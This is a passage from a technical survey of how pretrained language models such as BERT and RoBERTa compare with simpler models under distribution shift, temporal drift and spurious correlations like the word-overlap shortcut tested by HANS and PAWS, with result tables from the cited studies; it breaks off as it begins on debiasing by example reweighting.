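The thirteen models fell into three groups. The simplest used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The second combined word2vec or GloVe vectors by averaging, with an LSTM (a network that processes a text word by word), or with a ConvNet (a network that detects patterns in short runs of words). The third consisted of BERT and its relatives, which are pretrained transformers in which each token's representation can draw directly on every other token.

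Each cell in the table gives the score on the reference data, then the score on the shifted data. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for sentence similarity, where they are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Training source → test source | LSTM, word2vec | ConvNet, word2vec | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
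| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Images → MSRvid | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The gap between pretrained Transformers and simpler models is widest on sentence similarity. After training on headlines, the LSTM's ratings of MSRpar sentences had no useful correlation with human ratings, while RoBERTa's had a correlation of 0.755. On restaurant reviews, most models lost little when the cuisine changed. The largest loss across all twelve pairs of cuisines was 2.6 points for the word2vec ConvNet, 2.2 for RoBERTa and 2.0 for BERT Base. A few of the simpler models did worse, such as the averaged GloVe vectors, which lost 9.9 points between American and Chinese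 restaurants.

Some apparent drops occur because the test is harder rather than because it is unfamiliar. A reading-comprehension model built on GloVe fell from 39.0% to 29.7% when moved from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, but rose from 30.8% to 36.9% in the opposite direction, probably because the CNN questions were easier.

BERT also had trouble with a large enough change of topic. Its accuracy was stable across reviews of men's, women's and baby clothing, but it did badly when trained on baby clothing reviews and tested on music reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues call this shift extreme and closer to a setting where developers would adapt the model to the new domain.

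### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A sentiment classifier has no right answer to give for a newsgroup post about motorcycles. The best outcome is low confidence, so that another system or a person can take over. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and then gave them text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts, news sentences and image captions. They scored how anomalous each input x was by

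anomaly score = −max p(y | x),

which is high when the classifier gives no label a high probability. They then set a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign texts and counted how many ordinary film reviews it also flagged. A detector that guessed at random would flag 95% of them.

On average, the bag-of-words model flagged 88.4% of ordinary reviews as foreign, the word2vec LSTM 92.2%, and BERT Base 33.0%. When the foreign texts were newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model's threshold flagged every ordinary review, because the model was often more confident about the posts than about the reviews.

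BERT's advantage is large, but a system that raises a false alarm on a third of normal inputs isn't much use as a safeguard. More pretraining data did not clearly help. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a larger corpus than BERT, had an average false alarm rate of 43.0%. On image captions its rate was 61%, the same as bag-of-words and worse than the 52% for averaged GloVe vectors. RoBERTa did much better than bag-of-words on those captions by a second measure, the probability that a random out-of-distribution text receives a higher anomaly score than a random review (89% against 77%). Most captions therefore lowered RoBERTa's confidence, but it made very confident predictions on a minority, and catching those required a threshold that also flagged many reviews.

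Out-of-distribution inputs are harder to detect when they still belong to the task. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a RoBERTa classifier that separates human from machine-written text, training it on nine domains and testing it on a tenth. In all ten rounds, the classifier performed much worse on the new domain than on familiar ones. It still gave 99.4% of the 10,000 held-out texts a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, so its confidence gave almost no indication that the domain was new.

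### What else differed between the models

The 2020 study included no transformer trained from scratch. Word vectors are also learned from raw text, so the bag-of-words model was the only one without any pretraining. It was not always the weakest model. After training on IMDb, it scored 78.3% on SST-2, almost 15 points above the word2vec LSTM.

Higher reference accuracy explains some of BERT's lead, but apparently not all of it. On IMDb, the word2vec ConvNet and BERT Base were almost level, at 91.0% and 91.8%. If accuracy on the two datasets followed a probit line with a slope of one, that 0.8-point gap would correspond to about 1.3 points on SST-2. BERT's actual lead there was 4.6 points, which leaves about 3.3 points of effective robustness relative to the ConvNet. This estimate is rough because it relies on two models and an assumed slope. For sentence similarity, even a rough estimate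 is impossible because the scores on headlines are too far apart, at 69.9 for the best word-vector model and 87.0 for BERT Base. The word-vector models also encoded each sentence separately and compared the results, whereas BERT normally processes both sentences together.

Architecture could account for much of the rest. The LSTM and the ConvNet both started from word2vec, but after training on IMDb, the ConvNet scored 19.3 points higher on SST-2. It was only 8.0 points behind RoBERTa. Replacing word2vec with GloVe raised the LSTM's score from 63.7% to 79.9% and lowered the ConvNet's from 83.0% to 80.0%. Such inconsistent changes suggest that individual scores in the benchmark are noisy and that the 63.7% is an unreliable measure of what LSTMs can do.

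The amount of pretraining text cannot explain the result by itself, since GloVe's corpus was far larger than BERT's. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the diversity of the text and the self-supervised objective might matter, but they did not vary either one alone. Model size made little difference. BERT Base and BERT Large both lost 4.3 points between IMDb and SST-2.

### Noisy training labels

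Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models after flipping some of the labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training sets and leaving the test labels unchanged. They concluded that pretrained transformers were less robust to this noise than LSTMs and other simple models.

The conclusion depends heavily on the paper's measure, which divides the change in the percentage of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy. A classifier that guessed at random would get an infinitely good score, because noise would not change its accuracy. The model with the best score summed word2vec vectors. With 30% of labels flipped, its best accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.5%, while RoBERTa's fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, which was still eight points higher. But in a second set of results from the same paper, RoBERTa falls to 69.8% at that noise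 level, below the word2vec LSTM's 82.9%, so the size of its loss is uncertain.

This is evidence that pretrained models can tolerate bad labels. It is only weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar inputs, because the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews.

### Holding the architecture fixed

The effect of pretraining is easier to isolate when only its amount varies. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used RoBERTa models with the same architecture, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare models at equal reference accuracy.

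More pretraining text always improved sample efficiency, so the model needed fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy on the reference data. It also raised average effective robustness in natural language inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering. At least some of the benefit therefore comes from pretraining itself rather than from the transformer architecture. However, the comparison included no model without pretraining, and results on some test sets differed from the average. For example, more pretraining improved question-answering robustness on a set of biomedical questions.

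The same study found that larger BERT models were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Even there, the move from SST-2 to IMDb was an exception, because larger models did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between SST-2's single sentences and IMDb's whole paragraphs. The apparent change of style in the 2020 benchmark is therefore partly a test of length generalization.

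*First Align, then Predict* (2021) removed part of a multilingual BERT's pretraining by resetting pairs of layers to random weights before fine-tuning. Resetting the lower layers hurt performance much more when the test was in a new language than when it was in the same language but a new domain. Evidently, some pretrained weights matter more for one kind of shift than for another.

Comparisons of models with and without pretraining are easier to find for images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that on datasets with controlled shifts, ResNet50, a standard image network, averaged 60.1% accuracy when trained from scratch and 82.6% when pretrained on ImageNet. On real-world datasets, the averages were 52.6% and 67.8%. These figures are raw accuracies, not effective robustness, and ImageNet pretraining usually uses class labels rather than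 self-supervision.

### A robot planner with and without pretraining

In October 2026, Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues reported a direct comparison with a language model in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*. They built a planner for a four-legged robot in a cluttered room. The planner reads an instruction and a written list of object positions, then produces a sequence of actions, each with a target position. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8,000 synthetic examples.

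In the main familiar task, the robot pushes an obstacle aside and walks to a goal. In the shifted task, it must push the obstacle aside, walk to a second object, and push that object to the goal, a sequence absent from training. The researchers scored both the order of actions and whether the plan worked in a simulated room.

| Planner | Familiar task solved (of 120) | Shifted task: right sequence (of 30) | Shifted task: completed (of 30) |
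|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen, fine-tuned | 109 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen architecture from scratch | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer from scratch, structured inputs | 101 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt only | 94 | 3 | 2 |

The models in the first two rows are the most closely matched, since both used the same text format and training examples. Without pretraining, the Qwen architecture solved little more than half of the familiar tasks and never found the new sequence. Instead, it moved the obstacle and then walked to the goal, as in the familiar task. But this model had only 201 million parameters, so size is a confounder, as Jetti and colleagues acknowledge. The pretrained model, an "Instruct" version of Qwen, had also gone through instruction tuning, so self-supervised pretraining was not its only advantage.

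The transformer in the third row also started from random weights, but it received each object as a separate unit with numerical coordinates instead of as text. It found the right sequence of actions in all 30 trials, and in 27 and 30 trials when the researchers repeated the training. Pretraining was therefore unnecessary for ordering the actions when the input represented each object separately. But the planner chose the wrong position after clearing the obstacle, sending the robot towards the final goal instead of the object it had to push, and no training run completed more than two trials.

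The pretrained planner's 12 completions were fragile too. In two repeat runs it completed 9 and 10 trials and found the right sequence in 16 and 20. The researchers had fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights frozen, and they chose the size of those matrices by testing on separate scenes from the shifted task. With the chosen size, the planner completed 14 of 30 trials on those scenes. With the next larger size it completed six, and with the next smaller size it completed none, although it still solved 107 of the 120 familiar tasks. The researchers chose the scratch-trained Qwen by its loss on held-out examples instead, so the pretrained planner had an advantage in tuning as well as in its starting weights.

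GPT-5.5's low score is weak evidence about large models, because its prompt listed the permitted kinds of plan but omitted the one the shifted task required. When the researchers added a description and an example of that kind, GPT-5.5 found the right sequence in all 30 trials and completed 22, more than any other planner in the comparison.

### Drift over time

Labelled data can become outdated even when the topic and source stay the same. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) trained models on the oldest part of a dataset and tested them on later periods. They included a bidirectional LSTM with either random or GloVe word vectors, which gives a comparison on text with the architecture held fixed.

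The table shows F1 scores for the first test period and then for the last. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task and test periods | LSTM, random vectors | LSTM, GloVe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2015 → 2019 | 21.8 → 10.1 | 55.2 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 77.8 |
| Identifying a newspaper article's section, 1990–92 → 2002–04 | 59.7 → 48.0 | 73.0 → 68.4 | 84.2 → 78.2 |
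| Finding negative product reviews, 2004–06 → 2016–18 | 41.6 → 37.7 | 44.9 → 42.8 | 69.9 → 73.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1990–92 → 2002–04 | 89.0 → 86.0 | 93.8 → 93.0 | 97.5 → 94.4 |

In recognising names in tweets, the LSTM with random vectors lost more than half of its already low score, while the same network with GloVe vectors scored nearly the same as before. Such a large benefit from word vectors alone makes sense because each year of tweets had only 2,000 labelled examples and new names keep appearing. RoBERTa's score probably rose because the 2019 tweets were easier, since it scored between 77.8 and 80.0 on them whichever year it had trained on.

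Pretraining didn't stop accuracy from declining on the newspaper-section task. RoBERTa lost 6.0 points over twelve years, more than the GloVe model's 4.6, though it remained much more accurate. Newer labels helped every model. When trained on articles from the period just before the final one, the GloVe model scored 78.1 on the final period, almost the same as RoBERTa with labels from 1987–89. Recent labels therefore made up for the difference between word vectors and a pretrained transformer on this task. RoBERTa reached 86.6 with recent labels.

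RoBERTa's pretraining text overlapped in time with the test data, but this may not explain why its performance didn't fall significantly on the tweets. GloVe and the older pretrained model ELMo, whose text predated the tweets, also showed no statistically significant decline. Whether a model has in effect already seen the test material is a separate problem from how recent its corpus is.

Newer pretraining text does not reliably solve the problem. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) measured how much models gained from labelled data from the test period on three tasks using social media posts. Models whose pretraining covered that period gained an average of 2.0% on topic classification and 3.5% on finding names, compared with 0.6% and 3.8% for models whose pretraining did not, so newer pretraining text did not consistently reduce the benefit of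 labelled data from the test period. Drift can also be fast. In *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021), BERT lost between 4.1 and 6.5 F1 points on tweets about crises when its training examples came from an earlier time.

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) found that frozen pretrained encoders lost accuracy more slowly over time than networks trained on the task, but started from a lower level. In their text experiments, even the networks trained on the task received RoBERTa's token embeddings as input, so the comparison did not test pretraining against training from scratch. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a pretrained fake-news classifier remained accurate when only the time period changed, but did worse than a linear model on another shift, where a spurious correlation caused errors.

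The date of a text also affects how well language models predict it, which is the task they were originally trained on. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models do best on text from years close to their training year, and their loss rises faster for later text than for earlier text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises results from FreshBench, a benchmark of dated papers, news and encyclopaedia edits. Newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on questions about the period after their release.

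### Fine-tuning, prompting and newer models

A pretrained model's robustness also depends on what developers do with it afterwards. Awadalla and colleagues tested 350 question-answering models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. For most of them, the score on SQuAD largely determined the average score on the other datasets. After full fine-tuning, neither the type of transformer nor its size had much effect on effective robustness. Two training methods designed to improve robustness did not help, nor did methods that update only a small part of the model.

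Models prompted with no examples or only a few were clearly above the line. The best model given examples in its prompt was about as accurate on the shifted data as the best fine-tuned model, though it was more than ten points worse on SQuAD. Fine-tuning GPT models on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, raised accuracy on SQuAD but lowered effective robustness. This fits the account by Kumar and colleagues, in which fine-tuning damages pretrained features that the labelled examples do not involve. On one dataset, built from *Jeopardy!* questions and search results, only the largest prompted models kept an advantage over fine-tuned ones.

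In tests on inference and sentiment, Liu and colleagues found that models that had seen less task data were not generally more robust. Fine-tuning BERT with the task written as a fill-in-the-blank prompt improved average robustness when labels were scarce, but the advantage disappeared with about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. Models that had seen no task examples were on or below the trend for this prompt-based fine-tuning, even though one of them was a version of GPT-3 far larger than BERT.

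Newer pretrained models can still fail badly when the topic changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on choosing an answer from a list of options. On Banking77, which asks for the purpose of a bank customer's message from many possibilities, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 18.4% and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.4%. Fine-tuning without data from this domain raised the scores only to 19.2% and 56.3%. It brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, but the typical gap was still 8 to 17 percentage points in new domains, compared with 2 to 4 on familiar data.

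## Spurious correlations in the labelled data

Spurious correlations can cause errors even when the topic, style and source of a text are familiar. In the image experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pretraining usually gave almost no protection against these errors. The results for text are more mixed. Labelled text datasets often contain a few examples that contradict the spurious correlation, and pretrained models can learn a lot from them.

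### Word overlap, HANS and PAWS

In MNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the right answer is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. A model can therefore reduce its training error by checking for shared words, without working out what either sentence means. Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those pairs with a second shortcut about negation.

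To detect the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor", for example, does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Entailment is the right answer for exactly half of the pairs, so a model that always gives it scores 50%. The pairs come from templates in three groups:

- **Lexical overlap.** The hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as in the example above.
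- **Subsequence.** The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise: "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were nearly always right on pairs where the answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% on pairs where it was not. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

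*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for the same shortcut in paraphrase identification. The usual training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Zhang et al. found only about 1,000 pairs with identical words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. They made harder pairs by swapping words within real questions, using a language model to filter out unnatural results and asking five people to judge each pair. One of the resulting non-paraphrases is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

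Accuracy on PAWS is easy to misread because the labels are unbalanced. In the part drawn from Quora, about 31% of pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labels every pair a paraphrase scores about 31%, and one that labels none scores about 69%.

### The same architecture with and without pretraining

BERT differed from the other models in the 2019 studies in both architecture and pretraining. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) separated the two by also training the BERT Base architecture from random weights, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained every model for 20 epochs, kept the version with the best accuracy on ordinary data, and averaged the results of five runs.

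| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the model trained from scratch scored at chance and every pretrained model scored above chance. The scratch model was also much worse on MNLI, which, as usual, confounds the comparison. But in earlier work ESIM, the older network without language-model pretraining, scored 78.1% on MNLI, ten points above the scratch model, and still only 49.1% on HANS. If HANS accuracy stayed flat up to an MNLI accuracy of 84.5%, BERT Base would have about 13 points of effective robustness. However, this trend is based on only two models and could turn upwards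 at higher accuracies.

Pretraining gave no clear benefit on PAWS. The model trained from scratch scored higher than pretrained BERT Base, but this is weak evidence that it handled word order better. Most PAWS pairs are non-paraphrases, so a less accurate model can gain points by rejecting more pairs at random. All five models scored below the roughly 69% that a model would get by rejecting every pair.

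### Learning from a few counterexamples

A few of MNLI's training pairs resemble those in HANS. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailment pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, about 0.2% of the 393,000 training pairs. (McCoy and colleagues counted only 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) Such pairs are minority examples, meaning training examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models did better on HANS because they could learn from these examples.

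To test this, they ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They then removed pairs from the top of the ranking and retrained the models. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more pairs. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were near chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa Large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy, so the drop was not due to having less data.

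The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the pretrained models were probably also learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap. Results for the three parts of HANS also fit the explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs are of the lexical-overlap kind, and BERT Base scored highest on that part, with 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences.

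After pretraining, a few examples may be enough because the model already represents the relevant grammar. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that BERT can distinguish a verb's subject from its object, even though it scored 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects. Such a model needs labels only to learn that the distinction matters for entailment. A model that starts from random weights must also learn the distinction itself, and a few hundred examples are probably too few for that. This is consistent with the reduction in required labels that Declèves and colleagues derived for a much simpler model.

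### Why longer fine-tuning helps

BERT Base stops improving on MNLI after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until around the tenth. Tu and colleagues traced the difference to the minority examples. The model's training loss on them took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than its average loss took.

A likely reason is that each example changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. In batches of 32, one of the 727 exceptions turns up about once every 17 batches, so ordinary pairs dominate early training. As the model learns the ordinary pairs, its errors on them shrink and the exceptions account for more of each update. If developers stop training as soon as accuracy on ordinary data levels off, they may stop before the model has learned the exceptions.

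*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compares models after one and six epochs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy first where entailment is the right answer, then where it is not.

| Model | After one epoch | After six epochs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 97.3 / 3.6 | 62.0 / 43.5 |
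| BERT Large | 91.1 / 27.6 | 82.6 / 68.0 |
| RoBERTa Base | 99.4 / 9.7 | 98.0 / 76.8 |
| RoBERTa Large | 99.8 / 81.4 | 99.6 / 92.4 |

Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by the gap between the two figures. For BERT Base, the gap shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5, but the average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the model had largely stopped relying on word overlap without learning a better rule. RoBERTa Base's average rose from about 55% to 87%. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, so the quality of the pretrained model seems to matter as well as the length of fine-tuning. The training recipe matters too, since Tu and colleagues' BERT Base reached 75.8% on the same part of HANS.

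Bandel and colleagues also disagree with Tu and colleagues about how much model size and longer training help. They read the earlier paper as finding marginal gains, and describe their own gains as consistent and larger. Their results on PAWS were much weaker. The best model, ELECTRA Large (another relative of BERT), reached 56.6% after six epochs, still below the score a model would get by rejecting every pair.

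One proposed explanation for larger models' better results on HANS is that they acquire an ability to learn from rare examples during pretraining. The evidence is a comparison of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 3,000 new sentences. On sentences that a group of language models rated improbable, the large version of BERT had 15% lower perplexity than the base version, and the large version of RoBERTa had 33% lower. On probable sentences, the differences were only 4% and 8%. Larger models were therefore already better at predicting unusual text before fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why they did better on HANS.

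### Why PAWS needs more examples

QQP contains only 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words, and the pattern they illustrate is harder to learn than the one in HANS. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS. The models all quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a handful of templates and average 9.2 words. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, have more complex grammar, and often differ from their partners by a single swap. BERT Base and RoBERTa Base became less accurate as the sentences grew longer.

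With enough of these examples, a model could do nearly as well without language-model pretraining. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP and retrained six models. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%. DIIN, a network with only 590,000 parameters that starts from GloVe word vectors, rose from 32.8% to 83.8%. A bag-of-words model rose only from 29.0% to 30.0%, so the architecture still has to be able to represent word order. Similarly, when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, ESIM did very well on HANS, as did BERT.

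After this training, PAWS and HANS are no longer out-of-distribution tests. But DIIN's gains partly carried over to a new source, PAWS pairs built from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases. The score was 46.0% after training on QQP alone, 70.5% with the Quora PAWS pairs added, and 92.9% with the Wikipedia pairs added instead.

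A model can also learn a new shortcut from counterexamples. When McCoy and colleagues withheld one kind of passive sentence from the added data, the remaining passives were all non-entailments. BERT then scored 0% on passives whose correct label was entailment.

### Two meanings of "extrapolation"

Tu and colleagues write that pretraining does not enable extrapolation to unseen patterns, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps specifically with extrapolation. They disagree less than this suggests, because they describe different kinds of novelty.

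Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider features like the unseen tint, about which the training labels contain no information. Tu and colleagues study pairs that have high word overlap but are not entailments. When the training data lacks such pairs, high overlap goes with entailment, so the labels do contain information about overlap, but it is misleading. Pretraining can do little to correct a rule that the labels support.

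A small minority of counterexamples lies between these cases. In an appendix, Cohen-Wang and colleagues liken Tu and colleagues' findings to their own exception for the most strongly biased tints. They hypothesise that pretraining gives limited help in such cases but does not remove the underlying bias. They did not test this on text, but it fits the removal experiment, in which removing the counterexamples eliminated most of the benefit.

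### When the labels fit two rules equally well

Pretraining can also affect which rule a model learns when two rules fit the labelled data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 classification tasks to test this. In each task, a linguistic feature and a surface feature predict the training labels equally well. In one, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every negative sentence has neither. The test sentences have only one of the two features, so the model's answers show which rule it learned.

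The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 that it always follows the surface rule, and 0 that it favours neither. The test and training sentences came from different templates, so memorising the training sentences would not help.

The researchers pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa Base, whose pretraining corpus they estimate at 30 billion words. In some runs, they replaced up to 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface rule.

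| Words of pretraining text | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic, but inconsistent | Already starting at 0% |

Most models learned the linguistic rule well when it was the only one that fitted the labels, so the weaker models did not simply lack the linguistic features. However, those with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on two of the four features. Learning to represent a feature took much less text than learning to prefer it. In tasks where "the" perfectly predicted the label, only RoBERTa Base usually ignored it in favour of the linguistic feature without needing counterexamples.

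This is direct evidence that pretraining can change which rule a model learns from the same labels. It also fits the logistic regression theorem, since labels cannot determine how to divide the weight between two features that always occur together. But the models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa Base's corpus included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, and Warstadt and colleagues chose the network size separately for each smaller corpus. Their smallest corpus had 1 million words, and they did not test a model without pretraining.

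The preference also depended on which surface feature competed with the linguistic rule. Most models favoured the rule over sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over the rule. Natural language inference is harder than any of these tasks because it combines grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that models need more pretraining text to prefer such complex features, which could explain why RoBERTa Base still uses shortcuts on MNLI.

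### A fake-news classifier that learned house style

A pretrained model's performance can also drop more than a simple model's when a spurious correlation no longer holds. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a popular corpus for fake-news detection whose real articles all come from Reuters and whose fake ones come from other outlets. A classifier can therefore separate them by house style without judging whether they are true. The corpus's subject field, which gives categories such as "worldnews", was alone enough to identify every fake article.

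The audit removed that field, mentions of Reuters and duplicate articles. It then compared DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with a linear model that uses words and word pairs. It tested both on a random split and then on a split with different subject categories in training and testing. The main measure was average precision, which is high when a model ranks fake articles above real ones. The linear model's score fell 5.2 points between the two splits, from 99.95% to 94.75%, while DistilBERT's fell 12.9 points, from almost exactly 100% to 87.1%.

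Average precision tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, and their share fell from 46% to 12%, which probably explains part of both models' losses. The comparison is still fair because both models were tested on the same articles. DistilBERT also lost more ROC-AUC than the linear model, 3.5 points against 1.2. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher fakeness score than a random real one, so it does not depend on the share of fake articles. DistilBERT's best average precision after the shift, across five training runs, was 92.3%, still below the linear model's.

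DistilBERT was worse at classifying articles than at ranking them. At the default threshold it flagged nearly every article as fake, and only 15% of the flagged articles were fake. Its F1 score on validation data from the training categories was 99.95%, so validation did not reveal the problem. In the audit, models of both kinds trained on the whole corpus were only slightly better than chance at ranking statements from LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked political statements.

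This evidence comes from one corpus and one pretrained model, fine-tuned for two epochs with no search for better settings. The audit did not train DistilBERT from scratch, so the larger network or its ability to use context, rather than pretraining, may have made it more vulnerable. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which the linear model did not. The paper treats this as an advantage for DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of house style and may have strengthened the shortcut. The new categories also partly reflect where in a publication an article appeared, not just its topic.

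### Links between sentence pattern and subject

Larger and newer language models can learn spurious correlations too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied links between a question's topic and its syntactic template, the sequence of parts of speech in the sentence. In one example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, but gives the same answer to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

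The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model pretrained on trillions of tokens, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact always appeared in its own sentence pattern, so a statement linking a place to its country had a different pattern from one linking a book to its genre. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern used for another subject.

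The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right 94% of the time with the usual pattern and 40% with a borrowed one. Accuracy fell by 51 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 41 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not remove the problem. When the researchers replaced key words with antonyms, which changed the sentence's meaning, the 13-billion-parameter model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words of the right parts of speech, however, the models gave the original answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the pattern alone was usually not enough.

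Extensive self-supervised pretraining did not stop the models from learning the correlation. The researchers built that correlation into the fine-tuning data, so the results do not show that pretraining created it. The results also can't show whether pretraining weakened the effect, because there was no model trained from scratch for comparison.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the problem in existing models by rewording instructions from a public training set. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy on templates that counted as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

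These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model could therefore show a similar drop just because some instructions were harder for it than others. They could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick had trained on these instructions, and they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

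## Debiasing methods, with and without pretraining

Pretraining reduces some models' reliance on word overlap, but it did not stop OLMo-2 from associating topics with sentence patterns. Developers who want a model to ignore a spurious correlation therefore often debias it as well, by changing the training data or the training procedure. Many debiasing algorithms work with any starting weights, so they might partly compensate for a lack of pretraining. But researchers have tested them mostly on pretrained models, and the few tests on models without pretraining suggest that debiasing and pretraining correct different errors.

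### Giving rare examples more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a pattern that holds in most of them dominates. The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss ℓᵢ on each example by a weight wᵢ and minimise

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ.

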